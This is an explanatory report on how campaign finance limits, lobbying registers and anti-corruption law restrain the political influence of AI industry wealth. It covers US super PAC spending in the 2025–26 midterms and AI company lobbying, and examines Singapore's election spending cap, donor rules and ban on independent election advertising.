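# Campaign finance limits, lobbying rules and anti-corruption enforcement as checks on the political influence of AI wealth, with Singapore as a test case

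## How does private money reach policy, and which rules aim at which route?

Democracies restrain the political use of private money through three bodies of law. Campaign finance law governs what people and organisations may give to parties and candidates, and what anyone may spend to win an election. Lobbying law governs contacts between officials and people who want something from them, mostly by requiring disclosure. Anti-corruption law makes it a crime to buy an official's decision. Countries rely on the three to different degrees. The United States limits gifts to candidates but not spending by outsiders. Singapore caps election spending tightly and has sent a minister to prison for accepting gifts, but it has no lobbying law, and one party has governed it since 1959.

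The AI industry is a new test of these laws. AI companies, their founders and their investors hold a great deal of wealth ("AI wealth"), and much of its value depends on rules that legislatures are now writing.

Suppose a bill before the legislature would require a company that sells AI models to pass an outside safety test before every release, and the company wants that requirement removed. It could spend money to get this result in six ways, and all but the last are lawful, at least up to a point.

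| Route | What the company may lawfully do | Rules aimed at the route |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to candidates and parties | Depends on the country; often its owners may give and it may not | Contribution limit, source restriction, disclosure; spending cap on candidates |
| Independent expenditure | Unlimited in the United States, capped in some other countries | Spending cap on outside groups, disclosure |
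| Paid lobbying | As much as it likes | Lobbying register |
| Jobs for former officials | Hire them, sometimes after a wait | Cooling-off period |
| Funding of think tanks and research | As much as it likes | Almost none |
| Bribes and favours | Nothing | Bribery and gift offences |

### Money for elections

The most direct way is to help friendly candidates win. In the United States, companies cannot give to federal candidates themselves. Rules on who may give at all are called source restrictions, and they most often target foreign money. According to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), 81 per cent of the organisation's members, which are mostly rich countries, ban contributions from foreign states or enterprises. Only 53 per cent ban anonymous donations, even though nobody can tell whether an anonymous donor is foreign. Where officials do enforce a foreign ban,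 it can also apply to gifts by domestic companies. Wheatland Tube, a US company, paid a $975,000 fine for a gift that would have been lawful if a foreign national had not joined the conversations about making it, according to the legal news site Political Law Briefing.

The founders and staff may give in their own names, up to a limit that is the same however rich the donor is. *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), a chart from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers US campaign finance law, lists maximums of $3,500 per election to a candidate and $44,300 a year to a national party committee. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 over the cycle, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains.

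A spending cap limits how much a candidate or party may spend, which reduces their need for donations and so lowers the value of each one. A contribution limit on its own makes money harder to raise without reducing the candidate's demand for it.

Neither rule applies to a company that buys its own advertisements. Election spending by an outsider who does not coordinate with a candidate is called an independent expenditure. In the United States it usually goes through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums from companies and individuals as long as it gives nothing to candidates. AI companies and investors now fund several. Other countries call these outsiders third-party campaigners, and some cap their spending. *Combatting Corruption in Political Finance* (Hamada and Agrawal, 2025) uses a database of 181 countries kept by International IDEA, an intergovernmental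 body that supports democracy, and finds that only 29 per cent regulate third-party spending at all. *Hidden Campaigns* (2026), published by IFES, a non-profit that assists election authorities, describes wealthy donors and interest groups who put outsized sums into third-party campaigns to get round the official limits.

Disclosure, the duty to report who gave what to whom, is the check that remains when a country has no limit or the limit fails. The OECD found that every party filed its election accounts on time over the last two election cycles in only 39 per cent of member countries, although 94 per cent require such reports. Some of that is ordinary lateness, but even complete and punctual reports would miss some influence. The Harvard law professor Lessig (2011) makes this point in *Republic, Lost*, drawing on the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan. If a donor gives a candidate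 $2,000 and credibly threatens to give another $8,000 to her opponent unless she cooperates, that may influence her as much as a $10,000 gift. The public record would show only the $2,000, because disclosure forms don't cover threats.

### Lobbyists, jobs and research

Between elections, the company's usual tool is lobbying, which means communicating with officials to influence a law, rule or decision. The OECD calls lobbying a necessary part of democratic life, and the safety test shows why, since the company's engineers probably know better than any legislator's staff what such a test can measure. Lobbying becomes a problem when nearly all of it comes from one side. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a count showing that industry had hired 85 per cent of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Undue influence is lawful influence that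 is out of proportion to a group's numbers or to the merits of its case. This definition is hard to apply, because people who disagree about the safety test will also disagree about the merits of the company's case.

The rule aimed at lobbying is the lobbying register, a public record of who lobbies whom, for which client and on what subject. The OECD reports that two thirds of its members now keep some version of one. But only 12 of the 29 countries in its data with a working register require lobbyists to name the bill or regulation they are trying to change. In the others, a citizen might learn that our company lobbied the government but not that the safety test was the reason.

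A company can reward an official with a job after the decision it wanted has been made. Two of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed brought up Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising the technology industry. He later co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. The usual rule against this revolving door is a cooling-off period, during which a former official may not work for firms in the field he used to regulate. The OECD counts 42 countries that have one, or 70 per cent of those it assessed. The rule lets a former official's contacts go stale before he can use them for a new employer. It does much less to stop an official from going easy on a company while in office because he hopes for a job there, since he may be content to wait. The public seems to worry about this second danger. In a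 2023 OECD survey, 49 per cent of people on average expected that a senior politician would grant a favour in return for the offer of a well-paid private job.

The company can also fund research by endowing a professorship, paying for a policy centre or lending a university computing power it cannot afford. Bribery law does not apply because no official receives anything, and campaign finance law does not apply because no election is involved. The money need not change anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people whose sincere convictions already suit them. The public then hears more from those people.

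On this evidence, the strictest rules apply to the routes that specialists worry about least. The study draws on 17 interviews with experts from January and February 2024. Agenda-setting, the power to decide which problems officials discuss, was named as an important channel of industry influence in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, and donations and gifts in only 4. The sample is small, and the interviews predate the industry's large election spending, so donations would surely rank higher today. Even so, it's hard to see how a contribution limit could restrain the other three channels.

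### What counts as corruption

Nobody disputes that the conduct in the last row of the table is corrupt. The Brazilian construction company Odebrecht paid more than $788 million in bribes to officials and parties in 12 countries through shell companies and offshore accounts, as Hamada and Agrawal recount. The US congressman Randy Cunningham took over $2.4 million for steering defence contracts and was sentenced to more than eight years in prison. These are cases of quid pro quo corruption, the exchange of a benefit for a particular official act. Some countries also have gift offences, which punish officials for accepting valuable things from people with business before them, whether or not prosecutors can prove a bargain. *Corruption & Purity* (Rose-Ackerman, 2018) classes bribery and electoral fraud as clearly illegal corruption, and lobbying and campaign finance as ambiguous. Most of what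 our company would do falls into the ambiguous category.

The US Supreme Court holds that corruption means quid pro quo, and an example from Lessig shows how much this narrow definition leaves out. A company he calls Bexxon lets it be known that it will spend $1 million in any district to defeat any representative who supports a climate law. One representative quietly takes her pledge of support off her website. She and Bexxon have made no agreement and may never have spoken. She has gained no money, and Bexxon may not have spent any. The example works the same way with the AI safety test in place of the climate law.

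Lessig thinks an institution can be corrupted even when no one in it takes a bribe, and he calls this dependence corruption. A judge is supposed to depend on the law alone, so a court is compromised if its judges must please the government to be promoted. Congress, likewise, is supposed to depend "upon the People alone", a phrase Lessig takes from the founding era. When its members also depend on donors for their political survival, that dependence pulls them away from the people. Donors are a poor stand-in for the people, since by Lessig's figures less than 0.5 per cent of Americans supplied most of the money that campaigns raised from individuals.

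The political theorist Dennis Thompson had been working on a related idea since the early 1990s, starting from the case of the Keating Five, five US senators who intervened with regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan owner who had contributed to their campaigns. Politicians are supposed to raise money and help constituents, and at least some of the five seem to have had no corrupt motive. Thompson (2018), in *Theories of Institutional Corruption*, distinguishes such cases from bribery in three ways. The official gains something useful mainly for doing the job, such as campaign money, rather than personal profit. The donor usually gets access, a better chance than other citizens have of being heard, rather than a specific act. The official's gain and the donor's access are connected by the arrangement's tendency to subvert proper procedure, and no one's intent has to be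 proved. Most real cases combine features of both. Thompson adds that the emphasis on access fits the research, which has generally found no significant link between contributions and legislators' votes but has found that big contributors get more access.

Lessig and Thompson disagree about how complex the idea needs to be. Lessig's version needs only the pattern of contributions. Thompson grants that this is simpler, but objects that it does little to cover a lobbyist who gives no money and only travels and socialises with a politician. Thompson's version probably covers more of an AI company's influence, since the company can offer expertise, prestige and social contact as well as cash.

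It may cover too much. Bo Rothstein and Aiysha Varraich give the example of a trade union that donates to a party, which then passes laws that help unions recruit, and ask whether this is corruption or ordinary democratic politics. Thompson replies that scholars cannot discover a line between the two, so citizens and their representatives have to draw one. They may, for instance, ban gifts from a secret union fund but allow gifts that members approve. This is a fair answer to the philosophical complaint but a weaker answer to the practical one, because the representatives who would draw the line won office under the existing system. Thompson acknowledges that a politician who stops competing for donations while others continue is less likely to win re-election, and that the leaders best placed to change the system benefit from it.

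Much of the law in this area depends on which definition of corruption a country accepts. If corruption means only a bargain, preventing it clearly justifies bribery offences and limits on gifts large enough to look like disguised bribes, but not a cap on independent expenditure, since an outsider who acts alone has struck no bargain. Under Lessig's definition, that cap becomes an anti-corruption measure, and so does funding campaigns with public money or many small donations, which gives candidates somebody else to depend on. Thompson's definition adds rules on access, conflicts of interest and the revolving door, whether or not campaign money is involved. Thompson's *Two Concepts of Corruption* stresses that the benefit in institutional corruption is one the institution can use, so reformers cannot simply abolish it, because parties need money from somewhere.

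A country can also justify spending caps by equality instead of corruption, arguing that wealth should not buy more political influence. The election law scholar Richard Hasen has questioned whether dependence corruption differs from this equality argument. Lessig answers that improper dependence could exist even in a much more equal society. The dispute matters most in the United States, where courts accept preventing corruption as a reason to limit campaign money but reject promoting equality.

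### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, which people often confuse with corruption, is the state in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates rather than the public. Wei and colleagues set two conditions for it: a policy outcome goes against the public interest, and industry influence brought that outcome about. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, quoted in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), describes a broader sense that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would include all successful lobbying. The two-part definition is more useful because it doesn't count a company's influence as capture when the resulting policy is consistent with the public interest.

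Corruption concerns how a decision was made, while capture concerns which way it went and who pushed it there. Either can occur without the other. An official who takes a bribe to approve a product that deserved approval is corrupt, but the public lost nothing by that decision. A regulator who drops a safety test because every engineer she consulted works in the industry has perhaps been captured, but nobody paid her, so even good anti-corruption police would find nothing to investigate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the same point about capture, noting that the process "need not be a corrupt one".

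AI is a likely place for regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that favour it: fast technical change, an industry that knows far more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Both that article and the private-governance framework treat the risk of capture as a reason to be wary of regulation itself. This is in line with the classic account by the economist George Stigler (1971), in which established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep rivals out. Most of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues instead feared that rules would be too weak or absent. Our company might want either outcome, depending on its size. A start-up would like the safety test removed, while a giant that can easily afford the test might lobby to make it more expensive.

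In early 2024, most of those experts did not think industry had already captured US AI policy. They would have had trouble agreeing on how to identify capture, since they named 14 different goals that AI regulation should serve. Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* project are more pessimistic, and they count control of the public narrative among the industry's methods. They look to tobacco, pharmaceuticals and oil for remedies, including separating public from private interests and setting binding rules for dealings between government and industry. Such remedies govern regulators' conduct and sources of advice, which limits on political money do not cover.

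## What are AI companies and their owners spending on politics?

In the 2025–26 election cycle, super PACs with money from the AI industry spent $79 million on 68 US House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A few years earlier, the industry had hardly appeared in campaign finance records. Most of the money came from two networks that want different AI laws, and they spent more than $20 million of it fighting over one seat in New York. AI companies are also spending more on lobbyists in Washington.

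### The two networks

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single federal AI standard that would override state laws. Such a standard could cancel a state's required safety test even if Congress put nothing in its place. Two attempts in Congress to restrict state AI laws failed in 2025, according to the Washington news site NOTUS (2026), and the network supports candidates who would back a national framework.

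Four people supplied almost all of the money for the super PAC Leading the Future. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, half in August 2025 and half in February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. These figures come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, gave smaller sums.

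Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future and push for stronger safeguards. Its best-known backer is Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a non-profit in the network, and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). By the end of June the non-profit said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

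*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to one of the network's super PACs. Anthropic's restriction probably had less effect than it seems to, because a large gift for other work lets a non-profit spend the rest of its money on elections.

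Both networks accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, according to a news article that Rep. Lieu's congressional office reprinted, so they do not divide simply into opponents and supporters of regulation. They disagree most about whether a federal standard should override state law, though their positions on that are not complete opposites.

### The Fairshake method

Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and took its method from that group, which spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The method is to build a fund much bigger than any single race requires, then use it to punish candidates who favour rules the industry opposes and reward friendly candidates in both parties. Legislators then have to take the fund into account even if it never spends money in their districts. Lessig's imaginary company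 Bexxon relied on the same kind of threat.

Leading the Future funds separate super PACs to reward both parties. Think Big supports Democrats and American Mission supports Republicans. In mid-October 2026, a third group, Building the Future, began running advertisements for candidates who favour data centres. Public First copied the two-party arrangement, with Jobs and Democracy supporting Democrats and Defending Our Values supporting Republicans.

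The advertisements need not mention AI policy. American Mission spent about $372,000 on one that presented Chris Gober, a candidate in a Texas Republican primary, as a "MAGA warrior". It referred to technology investment only as a way to "defeat China" (Texas Tribune, 2026), so it gave voters no reason to think that AI regulation was at stake. Gober won the nomination.

In practice, the network spent far more on supporting candidates than on attacking them. According to White's tracker, it spent $37.6 million across 50 races, including $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. All of the remaining $8.2 million went to attacks on one Democrat, Alex Bores.

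### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Leading the Future run from under $40 million to over $140 million, mainly because some count pledges, others receipts and others spending. The network said it launched with about $100 million. At the end of 2025 its leaders said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million, but NOTUS found that the super PAC's filing with the Federal Election Commission showed $50.3 million. The difference must be some mixture of pledges and money held by non-profits, which do not file the same reports. By April 2026 the network was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

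Some donations also appear to be counted twice. In a complaint to the Commission in May, Campaign Legal Center (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for stricter election law, listed $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and another $50 million from its two founders. White's total of $75.1 million is too small to include both, so they look like the same money listed under two names.

Other totals cover more recipients. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes dark money groups, which do not have to name their donors, as well as super PACs. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* covers gifts from the AI industry to 851 federal recipients of all kinds, including $23.8 million to Fairshake and $42 million listed under President Donald Trump's name. Most of that $42 million must have gone to committees that the $3,500 limit on gifts to candidates does not cover.

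| Total | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $140 million | What Leading the Future and its affiliates say they have raised | April 2026 | Axios |
| $75.1 million | Gifts to the Leading the Future super PAC in federal filings | 2025–26 cycle | Citation Needed |
| $37.6 million | Independent expenditures by its network | 2025–26 cycle | Citation Needed |
| Over $80 million | What Public First Action says it has raised | June 2026 | Axios |
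| $79 million | Spending by all AI super PACs on congressional races | November 2026 | Sataua |
| Over $180 million | Gifts by AI companies and their owners to AI super PACs and dark money groups | September 2026 | Campaign Legal Center |
| Over $207 million | Gifts from the AI industry to all federal recipients | 2025–26 cycle | Citation Needed |

The $79 million is the most useful figure for judging what AI wealth did in the elections, because it counts money that super PACs actually spent. It leaves out the non-profits' issue advertising and all state races, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican candidate.

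### The New York primary

Bores is a former computer engineer who sits in the New York State Assembly, where he co-wrote the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. He once worked for Palantir and says he left over its work on immigration enforcement. He ran to replace Jerry Nadler, the retiring Democratic congressman for New York's 12th District in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary on 23 June 2026 effectively decided the seat.

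Think Big had spent over $2.4 million on advertisements attacking Bores by early May and $7.6 million by mid-June (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Sataua puts the final sum above $8.1 million. Public First's groups had spent more than $10 million defending him by mid-June and about $15 million by the end. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million. Including other outside groups, spending on the race exceeded $40 million, the most for any House primary of the cycle.

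Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. The industry had little reason to celebrate, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres. He also had the endorsements of Nadler and the state's governor, which would have made him a strong candidate even without help from AI money.

The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin supports AI regulation, so he has reason to prefer this account. Public First's $15 million must also have raised Bores's profile, and that effect can't be separated from the backlash using a single race.

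### The general election

Spending slowed after the primaries, on which the two networks had spent $50.7 million by Sledge's count. By 26 October, eight days before the general election, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races, although its network held $34 million in cash. Sledge compared federal spending records with independent race ratings and found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to general-election races that either party might win.

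Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left afterwards (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The bet in the title was the $4.8 million that American Mission and Building the Future spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. The $4.8 million is more than 5 per cent of all the AI super PACs' spending, so either forecasters had rated the seat as safe or some of the money arrived in the final days.

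The industry's side also did badly in other close races, but Public First had losses too. American Mission spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana, who conceded. In Florida's 25th District, Think Big spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, on whom Public First's Republican arm had spent about $857,000. That arm also supported Pete Ricketts, who kept his Senate seat in Nebraska. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost.

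### Donors and suppliers out of sight

Both networks include a non-profit that need not name its donors. Leading the Future's is Build American AI. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports on its planned multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state regulation. Such a group may run advertisements that praise or criticise a named candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", it must disclose only an annual tax return showing its total income.

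Public First Action does not publish its donors either, though Anthropic chose to disclose its own gift. When the non-profit sent its nearly $10 million to the Jobs and Democracy super PAC, the super PAC had to report the source of the money, but naming the non-profit was enough. Voters in New York could learn that Public First Action had helped pay for Bores's advertisements without learning who had funded the group.

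Campaign Legal Center's complaint concerns payments to suppliers. Federal law requires a super PAC to report whom it pays. Think Big reported paying 96.8 per cent of the $6.7 million it spent to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission reported paying about 94 per cent of its $4.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both suppliers registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. Campaign Legal Center alleges that they are clearing houses, and that the reports should have named the firms that actually made and placed the advertisements. The payments through new Delaware companies had passed $30 million by late October 2026, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

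This allegation is about suppliers, and the main donors to Leading the Future are on the public record. Campaign Legal Center suggests in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that a super PAC might hide its suppliers because consultants may not want the public to know they work against AI regulation, or may fear trouble with politicians who expect them to serve only one party. If that is right, disclosure would make this kind of campaign harder to run, because some firms would refuse the work.

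### Lobbying in Washington

Lobbying costs less than elections, but companies pay for it every quarter. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting. OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled in a year and Anthropic's had nearly tripled, which implies that each spent $1.1 million to $1.3 million in the first half of 2025.

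The older technology companies spend more, but their totals have been steadier. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of 2026 and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter alone (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*) and another $5.9 million in the third, the most of any Big Tech firm that quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, spent $1.25 million in the second quarter, less than Anthropic's $1.97 million.

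OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year before, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a non-profit that monitors the federal government. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Stan's add up to $4.4 million. The trend is upward despite this discrepancy, which may arise because POGO includes fees to outside lobbying firms that Stan's count omits.

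OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement. The *Financial Times* reports that the leading companies want to limit regulation and to shape the rules on data centres and on control of the most advanced models. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and about half aim to reduce its harms. Spending totals don't show whether a company supported or opposed any of these bills, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

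The newer companies commit more money to elections than to lobbying. Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future more than ten times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's single gift to Public First Action was more than five times what it spent on lobbying in the same period, although the gift was not for elections.

### Did the money work?

One reading of the midterms is that the industry's money failed because voters disliked the industry. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors corporate spending on elections, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centres and AI systems that nobody had asked for. A Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own area, and on election night voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Candidates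 also used the industry's support against opponents who had received it, as Andrews did in South Carolina. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The network's retreat to safe seats is better evidence for this reading than the election results. Democrats did well across the country that night and flipped the governorships of Texas and Ohio, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. But the network still had the cash and chose not to spend it where an unpopular sponsor could hurt a candidate.

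Other observers think the money shaped policy without needing to win elections. Bores warned during his campaign that the attacks on him would deter other legislators from trying to regulate AI. Campaign Legal Center also argues that big money in general affects who can run for office and what policies officials support once elected. Spending in safe seats fits this account, since a likely winner hardly needs $1 million of advertising but will probably remember who paid for it. Thompson's point that money buys access more often than votes applies in safe seats as much as in close races.

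Deterrence is hard to confirm, since a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record. The visible cases are mostly evidence against it. Lasher won while supporting the law that had made Bores a target. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill in Utah, campaigned against AI super PACs and won his race for the state Senate. But neither man faced $8 million of attacks, as Bores did, so their wins may not reassure a legislator who expects similar attacks. Bores told The Intercept that the spending also "really served to elevate the issue of AI," which its donors cannot have wanted.

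The AI industry did not win the high-profile races in which it spent the most, and its money made some of the candidates it backed easier to attack. Whether the spending bought influence over legislation will be clearer when the new Congress votes on overriding state AI laws. Judging how much money changes votes in general requires more research than a single election can provide.

In the Bores race, a spending cap on outside groups would have cut more from supporters of AI regulation than from their opponents, because Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future. Across the cycle, by White's figures, less than half of the $79 million came from Leading the Future's network, and much of the rest came from Public First. The Supreme Court does not allow such a cap in the United States, but where one exists it applies to Anthropic's allies as well as to Andreessen's. A cap would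 not limit lobbying, on which Meta spends more in a quarter than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in half a year.

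## What may be given and spent in a Singapore election?

During an election, Singapore bars outsiders from spending anything on advertising unless a candidate agrees in writing, which is stricter than capping what outside groups may spend. If the candidate agrees, the money counts towards that candidate's spending limit. The law doesn't limit how much a citizen may give to a party or a candidate. It mainly controls campaign spending, through several rules that would each be easy to get round without the others.

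### The cap

The *Parliamentary Elections Act 1954* (Law Revision Commission) lets a candidate spend up to five Singapore dollars (S$5) for each elector on the constituency's register. Most members of parliament come from group representation constituencies, where a party's team of four or five candidates wins or loses together. A team's total limit is also S$5 per elector, which the law divides equally among its members.

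The limit was S$4 from 2015 until March 2025, when the government raised it to account for inflation, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore increases election expenses limit for candidates ahead of general election* (2025). Polling day came about five weeks later. A minister can change the limit by order, except between the start of an election and the vote, so a government can still choose a convenient time to change it just before a campaign.

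The cap covers election expenses whenever the campaign incurs them, so a candidate can't avoid it by paying early. In 2024 the opposition MP Gerald Giam asked about parties that pay online content creators before a campaign begins. The minister Chan Chun Sing replied that candidates must declare such payments if the content is for their election (Prime Minister's Office's *Disclosure Requirements of Political Parties or Candidates for Payments* (2024)). The cap excludes a few costs, including the candidate's personal expenses. The Elections Department, which runs elections from within the Prime Minister's Office, says the cap also excludes spending on cybersecurity.

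### The election agent

A spending cap works only if someone can count the spending, so every candidate must have an election agent, and nearly all campaign payments must go through the agent. Candidates may act as their own agents. Anyone who gives money for the campaign must give it to the candidate or the agent. The party may pay bills itself only with the agent's written authority and up to the amount the agent names. The Elections Department says that routing payments through the agent closes a loophole, because an agent who makes every payment "cannot plead ignorance" of what others have paid.

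Within 31 days of the official result, the agent must file a return that lists every campaign payment and names every donor. A discount from a printer to the candidate counts as a donation. The returns stay online for six months, and for a year the official in charge of the election can demand the receipts or order an audit.

A candidate or agent who knowingly overspends commits an offence with a maximum fine of S$2,000. A rich campaign could easily afford the fine, but after a conviction a winning candidate also loses the seat, and the offender cannot vote or stand for three years. Only the Public Prosecutor can approve a prosecution, and a judge can excuse an honest miscalculation.

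The Act also limits what a campaign can buy. A campaign may pay one election agent, its polling agents and a reasonable number of clerks and messengers, so it cannot hire large numbers of canvassers. It may also hire contractors to put up posters and rally stages.

### Who may give

Only Singapore citizens and Singapore-controlled companies may donate. A foreign AI company therefore cannot give to a Singaporean party, and neither can a local subsidiary under foreign control.

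These rules began in the Political Donations Act, which came into force in 2001, and are now part of the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act 2021 (FICA). Parliament passed FICA in October 2021, but according to the Elections Department, its provisions on people in politics replaced the older Act only on 29 December 2023. The provisions apply to parties, their senior officials, ministers, MPs, candidates and election agents. FICA kept the older Act's reporting duties and added new requirements. Foreigners may not volunteer for the political activities of those covered, political donations must go into a separate bank account, and recipients must disclose any ties to foreign organisations.

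A recipient must report gifts from a permitted donor that total S$10,000 or more in a calendar year. Anonymous gifts may not exceed S$5,000 a year in total. A party need not report a named donor who gives less than S$10,000, but a candidate's election return must name every donor to the campaign, however small the gift.

Neither the election statute nor FICA limits the size of a gift from a permitted donor. A Singaporean who grew rich from AI could lawfully give a party S$50 million, as long as the party reported it. American rules, by contrast, limit gifts to candidates but not gifts to super PACs.

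Moving the donation rules into FICA fits their purpose, which is to keep out foreign influence rather than to give citizens equal influence. The Elections Department introduces the rules with the sentence "Money buys influence", but then discusses foreign influence. The spending cap has a broader purpose, which the department describes as ensuring a level playing field and preventing "money politics".

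### Why a super PAC could not operate

In Singapore, the independence from candidates that makes a super PAC lawful in the United States would make its advertising a crime.

Suppose some citizens who want lighter AI rules set up such a group. The election period runs from the writ, the formal order for an election, until polls close. During that time, an outsider who publishes paid online election advertising commits an offence unless a candidate or election agent has signed a written authority. Posters and text messages need the same authority even if nobody paid for them. If the group obtains the authority, it is no longer independent. The candidate must declare the advertisement, and the money must go through the agent, so it uses up part of the cap. The Elections Department's *Campaigning Guidelines Applicable from Nomination Day till End of Polling* (2025) lists this as one aim of the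 rule, along with blocking foreign interference.

The group would also have very little time. Candidates can sign authorities only from Nomination Day, and all campaigning is banned from the day before the vote. In 2025 that left nine days, from 23 April to 1 May.

The group also could not escape the rule by careful wording, as American non-profits do to limit what they disclose. Singapore counts any material as election advertising if people could reasonably regard it as intended to promote a party or candidate, even if it names neither. A second rule requires written authority for "election activity", which includes attempts to harm a candidate's chances. In Singapore, the super PAC attacks on Alex Bores in New York would have been illegal unless one of his rivals had authorised them and kept their cost within the cap.

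An outsider who breaks the advertising rule can be fined up to S$1,000, jailed for up to 12 months, or both. The prison term might deter an AI investor, but the fine would not. Officials can also order social media companies to take the advertisement down, and a company that refuses without a reasonable excuse can be fined up to S$1 million. Foreigners and foreign companies may not publish election advertising, even with a candidate's consent.

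According to the Elections Department's *Online Campaigning*, a paid online advertisement must state that it was paid for and give the full names of those who paid for it, authorised it and approved its content. The department publishes the candidate's declarations on its website.

### What outsiders may still do

Citizens may post their own views about the election online without permission, provided nobody pays them. They need not display the publisher's details, as a campaign must, unless they are acting for somebody else. Payment includes services, jobs and anything else of value, so a company could not reward a popular blogger with free software. Paying to boost a post, or sharing one the day before the vote, counts as publishing it again.

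The exemption favours people who already have an audience. A Singaporean technology executive with a million followers could urge them to vote for a party at no cost, while a citizen without followers could not lawfully buy the same reach. Licensed news organisations may also report on the election as usual.

Businesses and professional bodies may endorse a candidate or issue a press statement if their constitutions allow it. A statement that amounts to election advertising must follow the same rules as other election advertising. A trade association of AI companies could therefore announce which party it preferred, but it would need a candidate's authority to publish the announcement as a paid online advertisement.

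Outsiders have more freedom between elections. The advertising offences apply only once the writ is issued, so they would not cover a company's campaign for lighter AI rules a year earlier. But the wording of the ban on unauthorised election activity sets no start date, so an early advertisement plainly aimed at the next election is risky. The Films Act also bans party political films all year round, which would rule out many American campaign videos. The ban covers any film directed towards a political end in Singapore, with exceptions for factual recordings, documentaries and plain statements of a party's or candidate's policy.

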